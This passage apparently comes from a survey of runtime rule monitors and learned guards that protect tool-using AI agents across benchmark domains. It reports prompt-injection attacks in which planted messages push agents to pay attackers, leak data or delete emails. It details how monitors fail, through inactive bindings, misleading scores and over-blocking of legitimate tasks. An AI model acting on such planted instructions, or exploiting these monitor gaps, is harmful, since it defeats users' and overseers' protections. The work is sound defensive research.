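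A run counts as flagged if any rule fires during it, even on a call the user wanted. This makes the timing results hard to interpret. In 52.4% of successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, and Kekatos and colleagues count these alarms as preventive. But a payment or email the user wanted probably triggered some of them, and blocking that call might not have stopped the attack.

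On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Nearly all the missed chains ended in an action outside the five classes, such as changing a spam filter. STAC contains only attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how often the rules flag benign chains. On R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, which rules about the order of tool calls cannot detect.

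### Why the rules only recognised risky action types

AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals at all. The condition that no approval came earlier is therefore always true, and the rule about money loses its second half:

```
financial(a)  ∧  ¬ ◆ approved(a)        as written
financial(a)                            with no approvals in the trace
```

The rule now fires on every financial call. A simple list of forbidden words would produce the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, so the temporal logic adds nothing. STAC and R-Judge contain almost no approvals either.

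The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a general approval rule transfers between domains. The formula ran unchanged in every domain, but the condition meant to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones never had any data to evaluate. The figures mostly measure how often each domain's ordinary work involves actions that sound risky.

### What the payee and recipient conditions recovered

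Kekatos and colleagues then replaced approval with conditions they could check in the recordings, a known payee in banking and a known email recipient in the office suite. The next table compares each condition with the general rule it refines. Each row covers a single rule, so the banking figures are lower than those for all five rules together.

| Domain and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
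|---|---|---|
| Banking, any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace, any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee condition removed almost half of the false alarms in banking and kept most of the detections. On GPT-4o's recordings alone, false alarms fell from 11 of 25 legitimate runs to 6. Across all the models' recordings, the payee condition removed false alarms from 75 of 700 legitimate banking runs, and the recipient condition removed them from 37 of 1,376 in the office suite. Kekatos and colleagues report very small p-values for both reductions, but a narrower rule can never raise an alarm that the broader one didn't, so any change had to be a reduction. The ratio of detection to false alarms is more informative. It rose from 1.8 to 2.9 in banking and from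 2.8 to 3.6 in the office suite.

Some legitimate payments will always fail the payee condition, such as a first bill from a new supplier. In a live trial by Yu and colleagues, a similar rule blocked such a payment. The other general rules also still fire. With both conditions in place and all five rules running, benign firing across the four domains fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%.

Both conditions forbid sending something to a party that a trusted record doesn't contain, but their predicates differ. In banking, a pattern matches account numbers after the words "recipient" or "sender", and in the office suite another matches addresses under seven kinds of directory field. Kekatos and colleagues wrote no such condition for Slack or travel, so the replay doesn't test what would count as a known recipient in team chat. Untrusted text can pass a provenance check by imitating a trusted record,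 but Kekatos and colleagues removed the weakness they tested by accepting a value only from the result of a lookup the agent had issued.

### Errors in assigning tools to classes

To measure how well the string matching worked, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the detection results. The program assigned exactly the right class to 47 of them, an error rate of 13%. It was weakest on tools that send data out, where it recognised four of six.

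Using the hand labels for those 54 tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised benign firing from 29.3% to 43.9%. The program now recognised more risky tools, but legitimate tasks use those tools too, and the approvals were still missing. An alarm therefore became less informative.

An earlier mistake shows how a binding can fail in a new domain. The program treated any tool whose name contained "ack" as an approval. The developers meant this to match acknowledgement tools, but it also matched "Slack". Each time an agent called invite_user_to_slack or remove_user_from_slack, the program recorded an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. This affected 595 calls. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the mistake, the share of successful Slack attacks flagged rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The formula and the monitor were correct, so checking them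 could not have revealed the error.

### Missing approvals, times and states

Kekatos and colleagues checked whether the recordings contain the facts that history-dependent rules need. Each figure is the share of runs or records that contain a given fact.

| Collection | Explicit approval | User confirmation | Recipient or payee | Object of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0% | 4.6% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
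| STAC | 1.2% | 16.4% | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| R-Judge | 0.4% | 0% | 5.8% | 47.3% |

None of the three collections records real times, the state before and after an action, or whether anyone could undo it. They also contain very few approvals, and a better search would not help much. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, so there are no later approvals to find. STAC's users send an average of 2.6 messages per chain, and a search of these messages found clear permission in 39 of the 483 chains. The permission came before the harmful step, when a monitor could have used it, in only three chains.

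τ-bench shows that recordings can contain approvals when the simulated conversation allows them. Its policies tell the agent to obtain confirmation before changing anything. In every one of the 1,039 runs with prior permission (the 52.5% mentioned earlier), the user was answering a message in which the agent had not yet called a tool. The share was 46% or higher in both the airline and retail domains and for both models. Yet none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so a monitor would have to find it in the customer's words. τ-bench also contains no attacks, and therefore can't measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues recommend building a collection that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

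They also propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | What a rule could check with them |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Whether consent has expired |
| actor, tool, action | Who did what |
| object, recipient | Whether an approval covers this file or this payee |
| source, trust_domain | Whether a value came from a trusted place |
| approval_id, session_id | Which approval applies, and whether a contact is older than the session |
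| state_before, state_after | What the action changed |

A program running the benchmark could record all of these fields with little extra work. But someone would still have to decide what belongs in them, such as who counts as the recipient of a chat post.

The list also has no field for the monitor's decision. *Agentao* proposes a permission record for every attempted call, with a cancelled outcome if the monitor denies the call. Without such a record, a monitored run looks as though the agent never attempted the forbidden call. This happens in the transcripts of Yu and colleagues, where refused calls appear only in a separate log.

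### One policy in three languages

Replay can also test whether different engines apply the same policy in the same way. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, wrote one policy in Python, Rego and MFOTL. It covers four principles of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR:

- The agent must have consent before it processes personal data for a purpose that requires consent.
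- It may use data only for declared purposes.
- It may give a tool only the data that the purpose needs.
- It must not disclose anything that identifies a person after that person has asked for erasure.

The Python version blocks calls while the agent runs. The Rego version is for auditors, and the MFOTL version serves as a formal reference. The erasure principle naturally refers to the future, so Kahani and colleagues turned it into a condition on the past that a monitor can check at each event:

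```
□ ( erasure(s)  →  □ ¬ mentions(s) )      the principle
mentions(s)  ∧  ◆ erasure(s)              the alarm
```

Because Rego keeps no memory of earlier events, they gave it the whole trace as input.

They compared verdicts in four settings: a shop, an airline, a medical assistant and a bank taking on new customers. The Python and MFOTL versions found the same violations at the same points in all 400 traces, and the Python and Rego versions did so in all 720 of theirs. Four monitors also raised identical alarms on the STAC chains in the study by Kekatos and colleagues. These results suggest that a company can replace one engine with another if it translates the rules carefully.

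This agreement doesn't show that the rules keep their meaning in a new domain, because all three versions received the same labelled events. If the program that labels personal data overlooks a date of birth, every version will classify the call as permitted. When Kahani and colleagues hid 10% of the labels from the Python monitor at random, it missed up to 12% of the violations of one kind in a given setting, and with half hidden it missed up to 60%. They identify the labelling program as the main weakness of their system.

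The four principles kept the same formal definitions in every setting, but each setting needed its own list of purposes, tools and necessary data. The shop's support staff need an email address and an order number, so asking for a government ID breaks the rule there. The bank has to collect that ID to verify a new customer. If someone copied the shop's list to the bank, the engines' decisions would still match perfectly, but all of them would wrongly block the identity check.

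Even experts in data protection could disagree about some of the labels. Kahani and colleagues used a language model, given the text of the law, to check 251 violations that their own test had found. The model's judgments matched the test's for 99% of the violations about unnecessary data but only 71% of those about consent, mainly because the law is open to interpretation on when a support channel needs consent for another use.

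### How a live agent changes the result

After a refusal, a replay continues with the recording, whereas a live agent would react to the error. The verdicts are realistic up to the first refusal, but later ones depend on events that might not have happened in a live run. Suppose a policy blocks payments to unknown accounts, and a recorded agent pays an unknown account, looks up its transactions and pays the account again. The policy refuses the first payment, but the recorded lookup still lists it, so the replay treats the account as known and allows the second. A live monitor would have blocked the first payment, and the account would have remained unknown.

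The attackers in these recordings never faced the monitor either, so they had no reason to look for a way around it. Replay is better suited to testing the monitor itself. For example, Palumbo and colleagues fed recorded requests to FORGE to measure its performance under heavy load.

Yu and colleagues use replay to screen rules before deployment. They run each compiled rule over recordings of an undefended agent and count how often it would have refused calls in runs that passed the benchmark. This caught a serious mistake in a telecom rule. The written policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, yet it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition on the tool for restoring a phone line would have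 refused none of 44 calls, so they could tell that the condition was wrong only for payment requests.

However, high refusal rates do not always indicate a bad rule. On the airline recordings, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs, and the rules for changing flights would have refused 31 of 43 changes. But in live runs under the same rules, the share of successful airline runs rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the chance of succeeding in three runs out of three rose from 23% to 37%. Only the second increase was statistically significant. Most of the replayed refusals occurred because the recorded agent had made a second change after only one confirmation, whereas a live agent could ask the customer again.

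Other agents recover much less often. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five fairly small Qwen models on τ²-bench with a monitor that reported only that the call had not been executed. The monitor blocked 983 calls but only 620 different actions, because the agents repeated blocked calls. The agents later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of those actions (5.5%). When the monitor named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1%). *MENTOR* (2026) reports that agents also tend to stall under other monitors. One of these monitors used a language model that received only the executed calls, so it gave the same explanation each time an agent repeated a blocked call.

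A refusal in a replay could therefore mean a few seconds' delay for the user or the failure of the whole task, depending on the model and the wording of the error, neither of which is part of the policy. Even an exact replay does little to show which would happen. Sankar and colleagues' replay matched all 7,720 decisions that the monitor had made in the live runs. They then searched the recordings for small corrections that would have made a blocked call permissible, such as refunding the original payment method, and found one for 88 of the 252 calls that the monitor had blocked because of a wrong argument. In 22 of these cases, the agent had later made the corrected call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with only 7 of the other 66. Since no agent ever received a correction from the search, the recordings can't establish how many more of the 66 would have succeeded with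 one.

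## Live experiments with rules moved to new domains

Yu and colleagues ran live experiments, which can directly measure attack success and benign utility, while moving NOMOS from a bank to team messaging. They started with a version that guarded AgentDojo's simulated bank and extended it to the benchmark's other three suites: Slack, travel and workspace (email, calendar and files).

### The system that guarded the bank

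The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model. Each attack planted a message written as if it came from the user, telling the agent to do something else before the user's task. Because AgentDojo has no written policies, Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for the bank, which NOMOS compiled into three rules.

| Guarded tools | When the monitor blocks the call |
|---|---|
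| Sending or scheduling a payment | The user didn't name the recipient, and the recipient isn't in the transaction history |
| Changing the password | The new password didn't come from the user |
| All five tools that change something | Nothing in the user's messages asks for a change |

The last rule is weaker than it sounds, because a payment counts as requested if its recipient is known. Any other change counts as requested if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay", or point the agent to a document to act on.

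Without the monitor, 134 of 288 attacks (46.5%) succeeded, and none succeeded with it. The agent still proposed a call containing the attacker's account number or password in 122 of the monitored attacks, but the monitor refused all of these calls. The rule about recipients covered seven of the nine attacker goals, including some that involved stealing personal data by writing it in a payment's subject line, because the payment still had to go to the attacker.

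Yu and colleagues also tried planted messages claiming that the user had approved the payment and that the payee was known. Without the monitor, 50 of 144 such attacks succeeded. None succeeded with it, because NOMOS doesn't accept facts from planted text.

These zeros don't include some payments that the attacks caused. In eight of the 288 monitored attacks, the agent sent money to someone already in the transaction history instead of to the attacker. The rules allowed these payments, which totaled $710, and AgentDojo doesn't count them as successful attacks.

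Benign utility fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The monitor can't distinguish that number from one in a planted message, so it blocked the payment. Some of the loss came from runs in which the monitor blocked nothing, so chance probably contributed.

Yu and colleagues had already revised the bank's policy once. Its first version, like the airline policy in τ²-bench, required the user to confirm a change in a separate message. AgentDojo's single-message tasks could not meet this requirement, which lowered benign utility. The revised policy instead requires that the user's own message ask for the change. Yu and colleagues looked only at benign runs for this revision, but then measured benign utility on the same tasks, so the 70.8% does not come from unseen tasks.

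In customer service, by contrast, NOMOS applied the confirmation rule more than any other. That rule accounted for 61% of refusals in the airline runs and 84% in the retail runs.

### What the other three suites required

Yu and colleagues kept the monitor, the compiler, and the extraction model with its settings, but wrote a new one-page policy for each suite. These policies produced four rules for Slack, three for travel, and four for workspace. They also had to extend the system in two ways.

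First, the conditions written for banking couldn't express some of what the new policies required, such as where a web address came from. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the compiler two more conditions:

- The user did not name the target of the action, which might be a channel, person, address, link, file or calendar event.
- The message contains a link that the user never named.

The second addition was the check on argument names described earlier, which they needed because the payment rule's predicate, recipient_unknown, reads an argument called `recipient`. The email tool in travel and workspace calls its argument `recipients`. Slack's tools for posting to a channel and for inviting, adding or removing members have no recipient argument of either name. The payment rule therefore never blocks a call to any of these tools:

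```
tool                    relevant argument     payment rule
send_money              recipient             can fire
send_email              recipients            never fires
send_channel_message    (no recipient)        never fires
```

Without the check, the compiler produced rules with this fault in all three suites, and the faulty bindings refused nothing in any run. In the workspace suite, five of the six bindings were inactive. The attack success rate was 7.7% with the monitor and 7.3% without it, and benign utility was 87.5% either way. An operator who looked only at performance on legitimate tasks would have concluded that the monitor had no drawbacks.

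When the check finds an inactive binding, it takes the broader predicate, "target not named by the user", from a hand-written table in which it is the only entry. The check changed one rule in each of the three new suites and found nothing to repair in banking.

Yu and colleagues ran three versions of the Slack rules.

| Slack rules | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Legitimate tasks completed, of 21 |
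|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 70.5% | 90.5% | 19 |
| Banking conditions only | 18.1% | 28.6% | 6 |
| With the two new conditions | 14.3% | 57.1% | 12 |
| With the new conditions and the check | 0.0% | 14.3% | 3 |

The rules compiled with only the banking conditions were worse than the next version on both security and utility, so a large loss of utility doesn't always improve security. The last two versions differ only in the repair to one rule, so they provide the clearest comparison in the study. The repair stopped the remaining 15 successful attacks, but the agent completed nine fewer legitimate tasks.

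Replaying the attacks supports the explanation that inactive bindings let them through. Yu and colleagues applied the repair to the rules compiled without the check, then replayed every run in which an attack had gone through (15 in Slack, 3 in travel and 41 in workspace). In each run, the repaired rules would have refused a call that the attacker had ordered.

### The loss of utility in each suite

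With the complete system, attack success was low in all four suites, but the loss of benign utility varied enormously.

| Suite | Attack success, no monitor | Attack success, monitor | Benign utility, no monitor | Benign utility, monitor | Loss in points (95% interval for the change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |
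| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |

Yu and colleagues attribute most of this variation to how often legitimate tasks require the agent to act on a target it found by reading. A bank's customer usually names the payee or has paid them before. In Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarise the article Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message, which many attacks also try to make it do. The rule allows only targets the user named, so it blocks the legitimate task as well as the attacks.

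The broader rule lacks the bank's exception for known recipients, and nobody worked out what should replace the transaction history in Slack. A list of workspace members or existing channels might allow many of the refused tasks, but it might also let some attacks through, and Yu and colleagues didn't test one. The 76-point loss therefore comes from one strict version of the rule, and a better adaptation might reduce it.

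In the benign runs of the three new suites, the monitor allowed 29 legitimate calls that its rules on targets and links covered, so it did not block every change.

Travel's small loss is less reassuring than it looks. It amounts to one task of 20, and part of the reason is a weak rule. As described earlier, the compiled rule for calendar events checks only whether the user asked for some kind of change. It therefore allows legitimate events whose titles the user didn't supply, but it also allowed an attacker's event in a run where the user had asked for an email. The travel suite's one refusal in a benign run had a different cause. The user had asked the agent to "add an event", and "add" was not on the monitor's list of verbs. (The other four attacks scored as successful in travel only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, which a monitor of tool calls can't prevent.)

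Workspace revealed another fault in how NOMOS links general terms to data. The monitor treats a target as named if its identifier appears as a separate word or number in the user's message. This works well for bank account numbers, which are long and distinctive, but workspace files have identifiers such as 1 and 2, which also appear as list numbers in ordinary requests. In one attacked run, the monitor blocked the deletion of file 11, which the user had requested. The agent then deleted file 1, although the 1 in the user's message was only a list number.

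### How far the port is a test of transfer

The samples are small. The three new suites had one attack repetition each, and a single Slack task changes benign utility by almost five points. A second set of monitored benign runs again gave 14.3% in Slack, and gave 62.5% in workspace, so the large losses are probably real. The banking and travel intervals both include zero. The attack figures look better supported, but the 105 Slack attacks combine only five attacker goals with 21 user tasks, and all use the same kind of planted message.

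The way Yu and colleagues developed the system is a more serious problem. They wrote the policies knowing the benchmark's attacks, and they acknowledge that several clauses for the new suites name the attackers' targets. They also designed the two new conditions, the argument-name check and identifier matching, with these suites in mind. The zero in Slack therefore shows what the developers could achieve after studying the domain, not how well a banking monitor would work if a company moved it to a chat application nobody had examined.

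Yu and colleagues defend the policies by noting that three banking rules cover nine attacker goals, which suggests that the rules express general norms rather than patch each attack. They also point out that NOMOS reduced violations in τ²-bench, where they didn't write the policies. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes how well the system would work in a new domain without further changes to its vocabulary. To test that, someone would have to freeze the vocabulary, checks and monitor before choosing the domain. Yu and colleagues also say that their explanation of the utility losses needs testing on domains held out from the analysis.

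All these results come from the company that built NOMOS, and outsiders cannot fully repeat them because the company withholds the compiler, the extraction prompt and the monitor. It has published the policies, the compiled rules and the checker used for scoring, so a reader can still inspect the rules and find, for example, an inactive binding in the Slack set.

### Progent: a new policy for each task

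Progent (Shi et al., 2025) can generate a new policy for each request, which might avoid the work of adapting one to each domain. Its rules limit which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them during the run, and ordinary code checks each call.

Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking suite with gemma-4-26B as both the agent and the policy writer. They also tested some of AgentDojo's own defences.

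| Defence in the bank | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent with automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent stopped most attacks. In the 16 that succeeded, the user's request didn't include the recipient's account number. Nine of these requests were to pay a bill like last month's, three were to pay the bill in a file, and four were in refund tasks. A policy derived from the request alone can't restrict the payment to the right account, so it allows payment to the attacker's. NOMOS takes its rule from the bank's policy, which applies however the user phrases the request. In the bill-file task, though, it stops the attack only by refusing to pay anyone the user hasn't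 named or dealt with before, including the legitimate biller.

The comparison probably understates what Progent can do. Its developers report that hand-written policies cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 0%, and that policies written by a language model cut it to 1.0% and lowered utility by only three points. Yu and colleagues could run only the automatic version, because the public code includes no hand-written policies, and they used a fairly small model to write the rules. The difference in benign utility between Progent and NOMOS also isn't statistically significant.

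Yu and colleagues did not run Progent on Slack, where the comparison would be most useful. If the user asks for a summary of the article Bob posted, a policy written for that task could allow the agent to open links from Bob, which NOMOS's fixed rule can't do. But the request does not identify the right link, so an attacker who could plant a message under Bob's name might get a malicious link through, as happened with the attackers' account numbers in the bank.

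### Airline and retail

For τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues used the same compiler and vocabulary for the airline and retail domains, but compiled separate rules from each domain's policy. The results therefore concern reuse of the method, not of the rules.

They measured compliance with 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules that they had written by hand, so the monitor was not graded on the rules it enforced. The violation rate is the share of state-changing calls that broke at least one of the handwritten rules.

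| Domain | Monitor | State-changing calls | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

A monitor can improve this rate just by keeping the agent from acting. The airline agent did make far fewer changes with the monitor, but nearly all of the drop was in violations, as compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113. In retail, compliant changes rose from 423 to 542.

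The unmonitored rates depend on how one reads the confirmation clause. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, they fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. The monitored rates become 2.6% and 5.3%, so the monitor helps under either reading.

Task success rose in the airline domain, as noted earlier, but fell slightly in retail, from 52.4% to 50.2%, a change that was not statistically significant. The share of runs that succeeded without any violation rose in both domains, from 32.4% to 47.6% in airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% in retail. The retail gain almost disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes.

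The separate checker also exposed gaps in the retail rules. An audit found that the checker had missed refunds sent to improper destinations and exchanges of an item for itself. After Yu and colleagues added rules for both to the checker, the measured violation rate with the monitor rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The monitor's compiled rules covered neither case, so its own log could not have shown these violations.

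Of the 40 retail violations that the monitor allowed, 21 broke one of those two clauses. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, mostly because the compiled confirmation rule was not bound to the tool for changing a customer's address. A missing binding can let violations through even in the domain the rules were compiled for.

### The same rules with another agent model

Yu and colleagues then kept all the compiled rules unchanged and replaced gemma-4-26B with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from a different developer. This experiment tested whether the rules work when the agent behaves differently. It did not test a change of domain, because the tools, policies and data stayed the same.

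| Suite, with the Llama agent | Attack success, no monitor | Scored as successful with the monitor | Attacks in which a harmful call ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 60.7% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Workspace | 13.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The 10.5% attack success rate in Slack comes from the way AgentDojo scores one attack, in which the attacker wants the agent to invite a new user, add that user to a channel and then remove them. For this attack, the benchmark checks the calls the agent proposed, not the final state of the workspace. The Llama agent proposed all three calls in eleven runs, and the benchmark counted eleven successes even though the monitor refused every call. A company that compared monitors by this score alone could reject one that had blocked every harmful call.

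The score can also miss harm. In eight workspace runs, the monitor stopped the agent from sending data to the attacker but let it delete 37 of the user's emails, as the attacker had ordered. The policy allows the agent to delete only emails that it sent itself, but the compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for some change. In banking, the agent sent a total of $41,250 to known payees in 11 of 140 attacked runs. Four of the payments, totaling $40,000, occurred during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

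One of the travel attacks succeeded because the policy allowed it. The agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had named for another purpose. The policy only forbids sending such details to addresses the user didn't name, so even a perfect implementation would have allowed the email.

The airline rules also reduced violations with the new model, from 359 of 413 state-changing calls to 2 of 28, and task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the rules, the agent succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from tasks in which the right response was to refuse. Compliant changes fell from 54 to 26, so the rules did not make the agent good at completing bookings.

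### Soteria on three benchmarks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that use many tools. These 43 tasks involve terminals, files and documents. Soteria's planner, verifier and monitor worked in all three settings, but each setting had its own formulas, so these experiments don't test policy transfer either.

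They scored conformance with the same formulas that Soteria enforced and describe no separate checker, so a misstated or missing clause would not have lowered the perfect score. In Yu and colleagues' retail audit, adding two rules doubled the violation rate, which illustrates how much a separate check can matter.

He and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent completes it without breaking any of the formulas. By this measure, Soteria raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on Toolathlon from 11.6% to 18.6%. An agent without Soteria gets no credit for writing a correct file if it doesn't read the file back afterwards, because one of the formulas requires that step.

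He and colleagues also report completion as the benchmarks themselves score it, which doesn't depend on Soteria's formulas.

| Model | Airline, without / with Soteria | Retail, without / with Soteria | Toolathlon, without / with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% / 60.0% | 27.2% / 35.1% | 11.6% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% / 62.0% | 37.7% / 45.6% | 14.0% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% / 70.0% | 38.6% / 56.1% | 16.3% / 9.3% |
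| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% / 88.0% | 53.5% / 90.4% | 30.2% / 18.6% |

In these results, Soteria helped every model in customer service, and the gains for Opus were large. On Toolathlon, it made little difference to two models and reduced completion for both Claude models. Opus completed five fewer of the 43 tasks, which may be partly chance. Still, the claim that verified plans improve both safety and task completion holds much better for the airline and the shop than for file and document work.

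Part of the customer-service gain may come from the plans rather than the refusals. On one retail task, Opus without Soteria looked up everything it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. With a plan that specified the next step, it completed the exchange. A company that moved only Soteria's monitor to a new domain might therefore not get the same improvement.

The main results come from one attempt at each task. He and colleagues also repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria three retries for its plans instead of eight. Average success, counting only runs without violations, was 50.8% for Soteria and 48.0% for AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the single run with eight retries, Soteria had scored 60% and AgentSpec 50%. The lower retry limit may explain some of the difference between the two experiments, but a ten-point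 gap from one run of 50 tasks is weak evidence in any case.

### One guard across six domains

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a single guard in many domains. Its 580 scenarios cover customer service (118), email (117), calendars (105), finance (99), business intelligence (77) and internal knowledge (64). In 182 of them, the tools return awkward or hostile output, such as an error, incomplete data or a planted instruction.

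The guard intercepts each proposed call and checks whether the arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is relevant. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan up to twice before the guard blocks the call and alerts a person. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes all three judgments, although Naik and colleagues call the checks rule-based. The guard has no bindings to rebuild because the model reads the tool definitions and the conversation directly.

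| Outcome for Claude Opus 4.5 without the guard | Scenarios | Changed by the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 151 | 30 became successes |
| Passed | 429 | 2 became failures |

The guard raised the scores of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the prompt were less effective than the guard for every model and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

Naik and colleagues describe one implementation of the guard, which suggests that they used it unchanged in all six domains, but they don't establish this. They also pool its results across domains, which can hide a failure in one of them. NOMOS's mean loss of benign utility over the four AgentDojo suites is 28 points, which greatly overstates the loss in banking and greatly understates it in Slack. Without the guard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.5 on calendar tasks and 83.0 on customer service in the same software framework,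 so the guard had many more failures to correct on calendar tasks.

The guard in this experiment also looks mainly for mistakes in tool use, such as creating an event without first checking for conflicts, so the experiment doesn't measure compliance with a written policy. General knowledge and a clear tool description are often enough to catch such mistakes, but a guard couldn't infer from them that a particular company forbids refunds after 90 days or treats a channel with two guests as external.

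Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the results. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, and people reviewed every scenario, which gives some reason to trust the scores. But the same assumptions about which calls are necessary may be built into both the guard and the benchmark, and Naik and colleagues chose the guard's three checks after seeing which failures were common. A guard built on another model and tested on scenarios its designers had not seen could do noticeably worse.

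## Learned guards and trained compliance in unfamiliar domains

The guard that Naik and colleagues tested needed no bindings, because a language model read each domain's tool definitions directly. Supporters of learned guards think this could remove much of the work of moving a policy between domains. A model that has the policy and the tool descriptions can work out that a channel post has recipients, even if the tool has no argument called "recipients". It would probably also recognise "add an event" as a request for a change, which NOMOS's list of verbs did not. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that manually specified rules cover only the scenarios their developers foresaw. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) object that some rule-based monitors reduce a conversation to predicates or keywords.

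Learning-based approaches differ in what they carry into a new domain. Mou and colleagues trained a small model to classify tool calls, so it learns to detect harm in general but not violations of a particular company's rules. Kang and colleagues prompt a general-purpose model with the policy, so it receives the new rules as text. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trains the agent itself to propose fewer forbidden calls, and the agent carries whatever habits it learns into the new domain.

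### Trained classifiers with unfamiliar tools and formats

Mou and colleagues' guard, TS-Guard, is a seven-billion-parameter model. Before each tool call, it receives the user's request, the run so far, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis and then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During training, it lost a third of the full reward for each wrong judgment.

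The training set has 2,193 labelled calls. Of these, 673 come from AgentAlign, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, and 1,520 come from three domains of Agent Security Bench (ASB): academic search, autonomous driving and system administration. The test set has 5,237 calls from ASB's other seven domains (such as finance and medicine), 731 from AgentHarm (a benchmark of harmful requests) and 1,220 from AgentDojo.

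To check that the test cases were new, Mou and colleagues converted requests and tool descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found the most similar training case for each test case. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For AgentDojo's tool descriptions, the closest match in AgentAlign had an average similarity of 0.79 and a maximum of 0.89, just under the 0.9 they treat as a sign of overlap. The guard therefore can't have memorised these tools. But about 59% of the AgentDojo cases had a match of 0.8 or higher, and AgentAlign draws on 7,485 tools, so its training data probably included operations very similar to ordinary ones such as sending email. The measure also can't detect a change in what an organisation permits.

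When both "controversial" and "unsafe" count as alarms, TS-Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.8 out of 100 on the unseen ASB domains, 90.2 on AgentHarm and 86.2 on AgentDojo. GPT-4o with the same prompt scored 63.0, 84.8 and 56.6. ASB is the least demanding test of transfer because its unseen domains come from the same benchmark as most of the training data.

The results on AgentDojo depend heavily on how the operator handles the middle rating. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

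| Guard | Ratings that block a call | Harmful calls caught, of 352 | Harmless calls flagged, of 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Controversial or unsafe | 315 (89%) | 64 (7%) |
| TS-Guard | Unsafe only | 186 (53%) | 7 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | Controversial or unsafe | 352 (100%) | 540 (62%) |
| GPT-4o | Unsafe only | 349 (99%) | 181 (21%) |

TS-Guard gave 129 harmful calls the middle rating. An operator who blocked only calls rated unsafe would let through nearly half of the harmful calls, and would need labelled cases from the new domain to find this out. GPT-4o caught almost all the harmful calls but raised far more false alarms.

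In live AgentDojo runs with a GPT-4o agent, TS-Guard's feedback reduced attack success from 56.2% to 1.2% and raised utility from 26.9% to 42.8%. Stopping the run at each alarm gave a similar attack success rate but lowered utility to 20.8%. These figures pool the four suites and don't measure compliance with a written policy, because TS-Guard doesn't receive one.

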